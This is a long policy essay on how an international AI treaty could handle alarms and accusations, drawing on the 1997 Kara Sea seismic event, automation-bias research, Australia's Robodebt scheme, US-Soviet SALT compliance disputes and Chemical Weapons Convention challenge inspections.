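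The American position changed slowly. An Air Force study of 4 September put the event 130 kilometres from the test site, and the committee accepted an offshore location at about the same time. But in mid-October a National Security Council official was still telling Smith that the event was more likely than not an explosion. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), dated 4 November, reported an expert panel's conclusion that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to activity at the test site. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that this reluctance put the panel at odds with many respected seismologists.

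The event's location was the main evidence that cleared Russia. An earthquake or explosion produces fast compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared records from one station in Finland. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the August event than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, so the event could not have happened at the test site. The sea is about 400 metres deep where the event occurred, and a test there would have required a large drilling operation that nobody had seen.

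Richards and Kim had other evidence for an earthquake. The P waves were weak compared with the S waves, as they usually are in earthquakes, and a smaller tremor followed about four hours later. But NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) called the comparison of P and S waves inconclusive and reached no firm conclusion about the cause, although the location suggested an earthquake. In NORSAR's *Comparison of location procedures* (2002), researchers were still working on the event's depth, which the original stations could not determine. A treaty panel would usually need to know only whether Russia had tested a weapon at its site, and showing that it had not took far less evidence than showing what had happened instead.

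Human reviewers made this false alarm worse, since the automatic location had been nearly right. They seem to have treated the activity on the islands as confirmation. But Russia was carrying out weapons experiments there that it described as non-nuclear, and the preparations for them would have looked the same with or without a tremor at sea. Sykes counts five small events around Novaya Zemlya since 1986 and judges that all five were earthquakes, though Pentagon officials had called four of them suspicious or ambiguous soon after detection. He suspects that opponents of the treaty leaked the story to discredit the treaty. The CIA panel judged the analysts less harshly, noting that they had met the short deadlines policymakers expected.

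Other governments could correct the mistake because they had the data. Norway and Britain did their own analyses. The Finnish station, which provided especially useful data, was outside the treaty's network, and the nearest treaty station was out of service for repairs. If an accusation about a data centre rested on one state's secret satellite images, an outside expert could not challenge it as Ringdal did in his fax, because they would not have the images.

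### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Human reviewers in Vienna plainly correct the machine's errors, but experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, are less encouraging. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The gauges were always correct, while the aid was very reliable but occasionally failed.

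When the aid failed to flag a problem, its users responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When it gave a wrong recommendation, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from accepting wrong advice from automated systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average and the others 85 percent, a difference of 14 points after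 statistical adjustment. Qualified people who had been warned about such errors therefore still let some through. The trial was small, and because no group worked unaided, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

The Vienna analysts probably do better partly because their software is wrong so often. They delete four events in ten, so they have no reason to assume that the next one is real, whereas a reviewer whose machine is right 99 times in 100 gets little practice at overruling it. The analysts also have the original recordings and a physical theory to check them against, and correcting the list is their whole job.

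With the sensor in the earlier Bayes example, reviewers might be tempted to make the opposite error. About 96 percent of its alarms are false, so reviewers would get used to dismissing them and might dismiss a real one. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test could continue. A treaty body could monitor both kinds of error by secretly mixing invented cases with known answers into its analysts' work.

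### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed tools they would otherwise have had to reject, and shifts the blame for failures onto the officials who were supposed to catch the errors. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

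States might accept automatic shutdowns they would otherwise refuse if an AI treaty promises a review panel. The panel might then have too few staff and too little time to review cases properly, for example two analysts and an hour per case.

Some later writers accept much of Green's diagnosis but think better design can make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes safeguards familiar from democratic government, including collective decisions, limited terms and review by courts. These replies are persuasive about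 what good oversight would require, but Green's pessimism about whether governments would pay for it seems justified. It is also fair to apply his test to a treaty, since invented cases would show whether the reviewers catch errors before any state has to depend on those reviewers.

### Robodebt: penalties without a check

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of removing human checks from a system that still imposes penalties. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

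That method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Their average over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the software flags apparently hidden income in all 13 fortnights on benefits.

Officials had long used such mismatches as a reason to investigate. They normally examined the case and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the mismatch, sometimes years after the work in question. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system could treat the average as proof and issue a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty. This turned an alarm into a finding that the accused had to disprove. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many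 as 20,000 a week.

The government wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. In 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful, and it later agreed to refunds.

The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging had no legal basis, and that officials went ahead without changing the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its recommendations included a clear route for people to challenge automated decisions and independent scrutiny of the rules behind them.

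From 2017, while the scheme was still running, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished, and the software kept issuing debts to other people. Restoring a human check for each case would have helped, but someone also needed the power to suspend the faulty rule.

### When screening adds information

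A reviewer who sees only the reading that triggered the alarm can do little more than agree or guess. Screening needs evidence that could contradict the alarm, which can include the absence of an expected sign, as with the seismic stations that detected nothing. Analysts who suspect a hidden AI cluster should look for other things it would need, such as fibre connections, replacement chips and specialist staff, and count their absence against the alarm. A new source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, as the arithmetic of successive checks showed.

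Analysts also need enough time to find that evidence. In the Kara Sea case, the committee sent its alert on the third day, and the fax that contradicted it arrived three days later. A very large cluster could pass a training limit in three days, so an AI treaty could not always wait for similar evidence. It would have to let analysts say that they don't know yet, and provide for a response milder than a penalty in the meantime.

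Caseload may be less of a problem for an AI treaty than it is in Vienna, where the software has proposed an average of about 145 events a day since 1999. If a treaty produced 52 alarms a year, a small team could spend a week on each, provided rival governments didn't flood the team with complaints.

Finally, reviewers need the power to reject an alarm. The analysts in Vienna can delete an event without asking any government, partly because listing an event in their bulletin doesn't accuse anyone. If deleting an alarm also cancelled a penalty, the accusing state would have a strong reason to pressure the reviewers. The treaty would need to protect the reviewers' jobs and let them suspend an alarm rule that keeps producing the same mistake.

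## Private consultation between the parties: the Standing Consultative Commission

When analysts can't find an innocent explanation for an alarm, their government can ask the other state about it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body for such questions. It served two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), both signed that May. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government monitored the other with its national technical means and raised anything it couldn't explain at the commission in Geneva.

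The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the fullest account of the early years. It is the transcript of a secret hearing, which the committee published six weeks later. The main witnesses were Sidney Graybeal, who led the American side from 1973 to 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. The volume also contains a State Department report on each case.

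### What the commission could and could not do

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required the commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second category let a government raise a concern without alleging a violation. The two sides could also use the commission to volunteer information, discuss accidental interference with each other's satellites, agree on how to dismantle weapons, and propose amendments.

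Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The two sides met at least twice a year, took turns chairing and wrote to each other between sessions. Either commissioner could call an extra session. The proceedings were private unless both sides agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that this rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what his own government disclosed, but both governments kept most of the record closed. The minutes of two days of talks in June 1974 (Standing Consultative Commission, 1974) stayed secret until December 2003.

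Each side had one commissioner, so neither could outvote the other. Article XIII also provides for no judge, no deadline for an answer and no penalty. A government that disliked the answer could keep asking, take the matter to a higher level, build weapons of its own in response or leave the treaty.

Buchheim said that the commission spent little time on accusations and the great majority on practical rules, such as how thoroughly a side had to destroy a launcher before the launcher stopped counting under the treaty. The time spent on compliance was split about evenly between American and Soviet complaints. He said that if Soviet conduct began to dominate the agenda, the Soviet side would find some American conduct to challenge.

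### How a question travelled: the SA-5 radar

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The ABM Treaty forbade testing the radars of such systems "in an ABM mode", meaning against ballistic missiles. Without this rule, a country could have turned its aircraft defences into the nationwide missile shield that the treaty banned.

In 1973, American sensors picked up a signal resembling that of an SA-5 radar during Soviet ballistic missile tests. By April 1974 analysts had linked the signal to missiles re-entering the atmosphere, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles. These dates come from a Defense Department paper. In *SALT Compliance*, Connor (1976), a White House aide, returned the paper with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics".

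In Washington, a working group from several agencies first checked whether the intelligence raised a treaty question. Important or disputed cases went to a panel of senior officials, and the president decided whether to raise each one. The United States raised the SA-5 in February 1975, late in a special session it had requested to discuss compliance.

At the next session, held from March to May, the Soviet side replied that it had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not restrict the use of such radars as measuring instruments on a test range. The United States had itself provided the basis for this defence during the negotiations in April 1972, when it stated that its reading of "tested in an ABM mode" exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation.

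By then the signal had stopped. American sensors had not detected it since late February, and in late April the United States said it would treat the matter as closed. It added that it assumed both sides now agreed using an operational air-defence radar in this way would be inconsistent with the treaty. The Soviets later called the issue settled.

Neither side had to say who was right. The Defense Department paper doubted the Soviet explanation, because the Soviet Union had other radars that could have measured the tests without raising suspicion. It concluded that the activity, "if not a violation", could be called a circumvention. A court would have had to decide between the two, and that could have taken longer than getting the tracking stopped. But the Soviet military had been using the radar for well over a year and may already have learned what it wanted.

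The screening in Washington also kept some false alarms out of the commission. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected events in the Soviet Union that might have been lasers aimed at it. Analysts traced them to fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter. By contrast, in the Kara Sea case 22 years later, Washington complained to Moscow before its analysts had determined where the tremor occurred.

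### Seven questions and their outcomes

| Question | Raised by | When | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos | US | June 1973 | They are launch-control posts | US accepts this in early 1977 |
| Shelters over American missile silos | USSR | 1973 | They keep out the weather | US shrinks them in 1977 and stops using them in May 1979 |
| SA-5 radar | US | February 1975 | It was a range instrument | Tracking stops, and US closes the case in April 1975 |
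| SS-19 missile | US | Early 1975 | No rule limits its size | Missile stays, and SALT II defines the limit in 1979 |
| ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | US | December 1975 | The site is an existing test range | The two sides clarify the rule on test ranges by 1979 |
| Late dismantling of Soviet launchers | US, after a Soviet admission | Early 1976 | Work is behind schedule | Most of the work is complete by October 1976 |
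| Krasnoyarsk radar | US | 1983 | It tracks objects in space | USSR admits the violation in October 1989 |

The silo case shows how long it can take to confirm a true answer. The Interim Agreement banned new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and early in 1973 the United States saw new silos under construction. President Nixon asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about them that June. American officials had already guessed that the silos were command posts but couldn't confirm it. Even after intelligence supported this guess, they worried that the Soviet Union might later put missiles in as many as 150 of them. The Soviets would not agree to a visible design change that ruled this out. The United States kept the question open until it was satisfied by further intelligence, about three and a half years after Nixon first asked.

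In the shelter case, the Soviet Union accused the United States of deliberate concealment. Since 1962, American crews had put small covers over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. Around 1973 they began using much larger ones, of about 2,700 square feet, so that they could cure concrete and weld in bad weather. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The American explanation of their purpose seems to have been true, but the shelters still kept Soviet satellites from seeing the silos.

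The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in early 1977 but denied that it had ever been out of compliance. The Soviets were not satisfied, and in November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell which silos held missiles with several warheads, which mattered for the SALT II treaty then under negotiation. The United States gave up the shelters six months later, and the two sides wrote a ban on such covers into SALT II. Graybeal considered the complaint about the shelters the only legitimate one the Soviets had made.

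The Soviet Union had to dismantle an older launcher for each new submarine launcher above a total of 740, within four months of the new submarine's first sea trials. By early 1976 it was late on 41 of the 51 launchers then due. The Americans were preparing to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. The Soviets also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. This was effectively an interim measure, and the two sides agreed on it without a finding or a vote.

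The State Department reported that the Soviets had kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, drawing on intelligence documents, called the Soviet assurance in June a lie and wrote that the work had continued until October. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* partly supports him. Of the 67 launchers due to be dismantled by early October 1976, the CIA could count only 39 as fully dismantled. Another 20 were at sites where the work was essentially complete but equipment remained. If the 67 include the earlier 51, at least 12 of those 51 still fell short of the agreed procedures.

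Graybeal called the missed deadline a clear violation of the procedures, and the only Soviet violation he knew of. But he and the CIA's witness did not consider it a breach of the Interim Agreement, because they had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. A year earlier, candid Soviet reporting had corrected American intelligence. The United States had expected the Soviets to report 6 submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but they reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed the higher figure.

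The SS-19 was a new Soviet missile with about 50 percent more volume than the "light" missile it replaced. In 1972 the Soviets had rejected any numerical definition of a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own. When the United States raised the SS-19 in the commission, the Soviets replied that negotiators had settled the question in 1972. The commission soon left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who made the SS-19's size the upper limit for a light missile.

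### Whether violations were talked away

Buchheim assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the questioned practice or new information had resolved the American concern. That fairly describes the silo and SA-5 cases, but not the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept deploying and which still worried Washington.

Critics in the Reagan administration thought the approach was mistaken. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, who dismissed the commission as a technical forum for ambiguities when "the problem is violations". He argued, with support from the president's arms adviser Paul Nitze, that the previous administration had settled its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had already done. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of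 Verification* argued separately that the agreements had gaps because these suited weapons the Soviets were developing, so a finding that Moscow had kept to the text offered little reassurance.

The SS-19 supports Heritage's argument, though the failure was in the 1972 negotiations, since a consultative body can't enforce a limit that one party refused to sign. Perle's argument fits Kamchatka best. The Soviets installed a new ABM radar at a site missing from the American list of test ranges, and the United States eventually accepted the site as an existing range. But an older ABM radar had stood there when the treaty was signed, and the State Department thought the new one strategically insignificant. Perle's argument doesn't fit the SA-5, where the practice stopped, or the silos, where there was no violation to accept.

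Graybeal also defended some vague wording. He wanted clear definitions of what the treaties limited, but thought that exact numbers for a phrase like "tested in an ABM mode" would have encouraged the Soviets to design a test just outside them. A general phrase left the United States free to challenge anything suspicious. An AI treaty with a FLOP limit would have the problem he feared, since a state could stop just short of the limit or divide the work between two runs, as Estmark may have done. But vague wording also gives the accused state more room to argue. Graybeal warned negotiators against trying to solve this by stating their own interpretation and treating the other side's silence as consent.

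The senators worried more about whether the Americans would be willing to complain. John Glenn said that a president who had spent millions of dollars selling a treaty to the public would not want to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that an administration that believed in the treaty would raise doubts early, because unanswered suspicions would destroy it. It is hard to say who was right. Buchheim confirmed that the commission's congressional overseers received its agreed understandings but, as far as he knew, were not told which questions officials had decided not to raise. An AI treaty could avoid this weakness by requiring each government to show an oversight body the alarms it closed and its reasons for closing them.

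Privacy had a similar drawback. Buchheim thought privacy made the talks work, since Soviet delegates would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a closed room but resented it in public. But Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that voters who heard a specific accusation and only a general reassurance would believe the accusation. The paper in Connor's file had already conceded that secrecy may have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating".

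### Public accusations and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Senate never approved SALT II. President Carter asked it to postpone the debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and relations between the two countries deteriorated. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the first Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The administration also began publishing its own accusations. By early 1985 it had charged the Soviet Union with 14 violations, which it rated from certain to questionable. By then, many officials wanted to abolish the commission.

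The commission continued to meet. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* describes several weeks of intense work across the executive branch to prepare for its 29th session. In June 1985 the commissioners agreed on new limits on operating air-defence equipment during missile-defence tests, but the most serious case of the decade went badly.

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

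Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, uses a leaked secret report to describe the private exchange that followed. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, called the radar a violation and asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused. He called the charge groundless and said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft during launch and landing.

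Ellis replied that a radar with that location and orientation could not follow the launches or landings of Soviet crewed spacecraft. The radar also looked like others that the Soviets had identified as early-warning stations, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The commission had therefore done part of its job by obtaining an explanation that American analysts could test and reject. But the commission had no next step, and construction continued.

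In December 1986 a Soviet official conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland, but the Soviet government continued its public denials. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photograph that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), appeared to confirm the American charge. The Soviets gave American visitors a rare tour of the site that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so.

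Moscow stopped construction in October 1987 and described this as a gesture of goodwill. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that in July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Moscow still denied any violation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

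The United States was sure that the Soviet radar violated the treaty, but it also had difficulty deciding how to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* describes a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", which officials did not expect to finish until a week before the 1988 election. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted a formal finding of "material breach", which would have let the United States suspend or abandon the treaty at once. Secretary of State George Shultz opposed this and won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won’t Scrap ABM Pact*. The United States instead put pressure on the Soviet Union by declaring that it would conclude no new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood.

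In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the Americans that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. That may be partly true, but the internal note shows that at least one official had understood the problem almost three years earlier.

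Krasnoyarsk is the critics' best case, because the commission received a false explanation and could do nothing about it. Everard's point about publicity doesn't explain this failure, since Starodubov gave his answer in private, before the administration had published its first report on Soviet violations. But public accusation didn't work quickly either. The Soviet Union admitted the violation more than five years after that report, under a reforming leadership that wanted a new arms treaty and had been told that the radar was an obstacle to it.

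The delay also did little damage. The Soviets never finished the radar, and in 1985 the head of the US arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, said that no Soviet violation had yet harmed American security. The two governments had time to argue for six years because the radar's building took even longer to construct.

### The successor commissions

The Standing Consultative Commission lasted until the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Later treaties copied its basic design of two delegations meeting in private, with no judge and no penalties. They added on-site inspections and regular data exchanges, so their commissions no longer had to rely only on satellites and the other side's word.

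Despite private consultations, Russia spent years denying that it had breached the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a new cruise missile violated the treaty. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met about the missile in November 2016 and December 2017. Russia acknowledged the missile only after American officials had publicly given its designation, and it never accepted that the range was illegal. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

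New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Russia used it to complain that the American method of converting some bombers and submarine launchers to non-nuclear use was reversible, and the two sides never fully settled the matter. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and it then called off a commission session planned for that November in Cairo.

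In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty, partly because it would not hold the session. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, though his government said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

A private commission with no vote can work only if both governments attend. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the Soviet Union at least gave an answer that the United States could examine. In 2022 the United States could not get a meeting, and New START had no body that could take the case further without Russia. An AI treaty could provide that a missed consultation automatically opens the next stage, so that the accused could not protect itself by refusing to attend. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows a challenge inspection whether or not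 its clarification procedure succeeds.

### What consultation needs

The American and Soviet commissioners had comparable power over each other. Both governments feared the other's missiles and had something to lose if the treaties failed, and each could answer a complaint with one of its own. This led to some pointless arguments, such as one over a Soviet inquiry about 177 American launchers that had been out of use since 1966, but it also meant that neither side could ignore a question. The SALT II talks gave both sides another reason to settle, and several disputes ended as part of that larger bargain.

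The United States and China might have a similar relationship under an AI treaty, but a small state that depends on one of them for chips would not. If it suspected its supplier of a secret training run and raised the matter privately, the supplier might deny it and delay chip shipments in retaliation. The small state would do better if the treaty's technical staff could ask on its behalf.

Each side also needs its own evidence to recognise a false answer and to see whether the other has changed its conduct. American sensors could detect that the SA-5 signal had stopped, but a satellite over a data centre can't show whether the operator is still using its chips for a forbidden training run. Consultation about AI would therefore depend on monitors inside the site, or on records that the accused side can't alter.

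Raising a question can also expose intelligence sources and capabilities. Graybeal warned that the Soviets could use the commission to learn what American intelligence could detect, but he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising a question. It might do so under an AI treaty, where the best evidence could come from one of the few engineers who knew about a project. An accusation detailed enough to be hard to deny could identify the informant.

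The shortage of time is harder to fix. The fastest dated reply in these cases took 11 days. The American commissioner raised the Kamchatka radar on 8 December 1975, and the Soviets answered on 19 December. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents described earlier could pass the training limit more than three times. Some draft AI agreements set deadlines, which would help when officials are slow, but a government could still meet them with a false reply.

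In 1983, Ellis rightly asked the Soviets to stop building while the two sides talked, but the treaty let them refuse. If an AI treaty also let the accused state refuse, that state could prolong the talks until it had finished its model.

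## Inspection on demand under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can have inspectors sent to the suspected site, and the accused state has no right to refuse them. The treaty took effect in 1997, has 193 members, and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the treaty. It has a Conference in which every member has a vote, an Executive Council of 41 member states, and a staff of inspectors and officials under a Director-General.

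OPCW inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. The negotiators added challenge inspections for sites that a violator would leave undeclared. No state had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so the treaty text and some rehearsals are the only guide to how a challenge inspection would work.

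### From the request to the final report

Article IX of the treaty grants the right to an inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex contains the detailed timetable. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Article IX in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and Part X in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

A state that suspects another of violating the convention can first ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours. Either way, the accused state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information and have experts examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the state that raised it can request a special session of the Conference.

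China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust these consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, as Greengarden (2020) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European reading is more convincing because the clause on consultation opens by protecting the right to an inspection, and because the negotiators replaced "shall make every effort" in an earlier draft with the weaker "should, whenever possible". An accused state could still use the opposing reading to justify obstruction.

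A state requests an inspection from the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must specify the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach, and include the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can provide the exact location later.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | Director-General confirms receipt |
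| 12 hours after the request | Council loses its chance to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | Accused state learns the location |
| 12 hours after arrival at the point of entry | Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | Accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | Inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the watch on its exits |
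| 108 hours after arrival | Inspectors get access inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours after access | Inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | Inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | Accused state receives the draft final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | Inspectors submit the final report |

The Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, 31 of the 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Since the threshold counts every member, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. If both states sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if any nine other members are absent or abstain. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates. The test-ban treaty,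 by contrast, requires a vote to approve an inspection.

The limit of 108 hours allows 36 hours to reach the perimeter and 72 more to argue about where it should run. Greengarden expected Syria to propose a much narrower perimeter, but the treaty requires any alternative to include the whole requested area. A violator might prefer a larger one anyway. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection and noted that a bigger site offers more places to hide things. The limits are shorter at sites a state has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours.

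If every step takes as long as the convention allows, the inspection ends eight days after the inspectors land, and the final report arrives 30 days later. A large cluster could finish a forbidden training run before inspectors entered the site, so an AI treaty would need shorter time limits or a way to halt the computing first.

Exit monitoring also has gaps. Inspectors may check lorries and other vehicles leaving the site, but not private cars or people on foot. During one rehearsal at a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles drove out, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. That approach makes sense for tonnes of nerve agent, but a trained AI model fits on a drive in someone's pocket and can be sent out over a network. Inspectors at a data centre would therefore have to secure its network connections as well as its gates.

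### Managed access

An inspected site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as a new industrial process or military equipment. Under managed access, the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors may see in each place. The state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether substances on the treaty's lists are present. It can also have the inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to inspect or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area.

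A state that withholds something must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation, and the inspectors assess in their final report how far it cooperated. But nobody at the site can rule on what counts as a reasonable effort, so a dispute over a locked room could be recorded in the report without being resolved.

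British officials concluded from their rehearsals that some form of access is possible in even the most sensitive building, but inspectors may still not learn enough. In the workshop's scenario, the inspected state let them enter 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If the evidence were in one room, they would have a one-in-three chance of finding it. If it were in three, they would have about a 74 percent chance of entering at least one of those rooms. Some participants objected that random selection suits places that look alike, such as a row of storage bunkers, and wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing.

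Chemical analysis involves a similar compromise. At the strictest setting, software on the inspectors' instrument reports only whether a sample contains any of the most dangerous listed chemicals. It doesn't name the substance or show the chemist whether the machine is working properly, and it misses new, unlisted agents. The workshop's alternative was to run the full analysis while the inspected state watched.

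In a data centre, logging off the computers would hide the main evidence. An AI treaty might instead use a program that reads a cluster's logs and reports only whether any training run exceeded the limit. That would protect the models' design. But the inspectors would have to trust the logs, and a violator could try to disguise a training run as work the program doesn't count.

### Why no state has asked

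The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention but never requested an inspection there. In 2000 it alleged that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, according to Greengarden. Iran denied the charge. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool".

Tucker suspected that Washington did not want to reveal its intelligence. The treaty sets no standard of proof for a request, and the accuser need not name its sources, but inspectors need precise details to find anything in 84 hours. The workshop assumed that anything governments told the Council would leak. Tucker's explanation is plausible, but the same facts would also fit if American intelligence was good enough to support a general accusation and too vague to identify a building.

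Fear of an inconclusive result is also a good explanation. Participants at the workshop thought a violator would be unlikely to admit inspectors to a room full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. Finding nothing would then prove little. Suppose a government is 60 percent sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof at 40 percent of guilty sites and never at an innocent one. If they find nothing, the probability of a violation falls only to about 47 percent, but the accused state would announce that the inspection had cleared it. The accuser could request another inspection, since the treaty sets no quota, but it would have lost some credibility.

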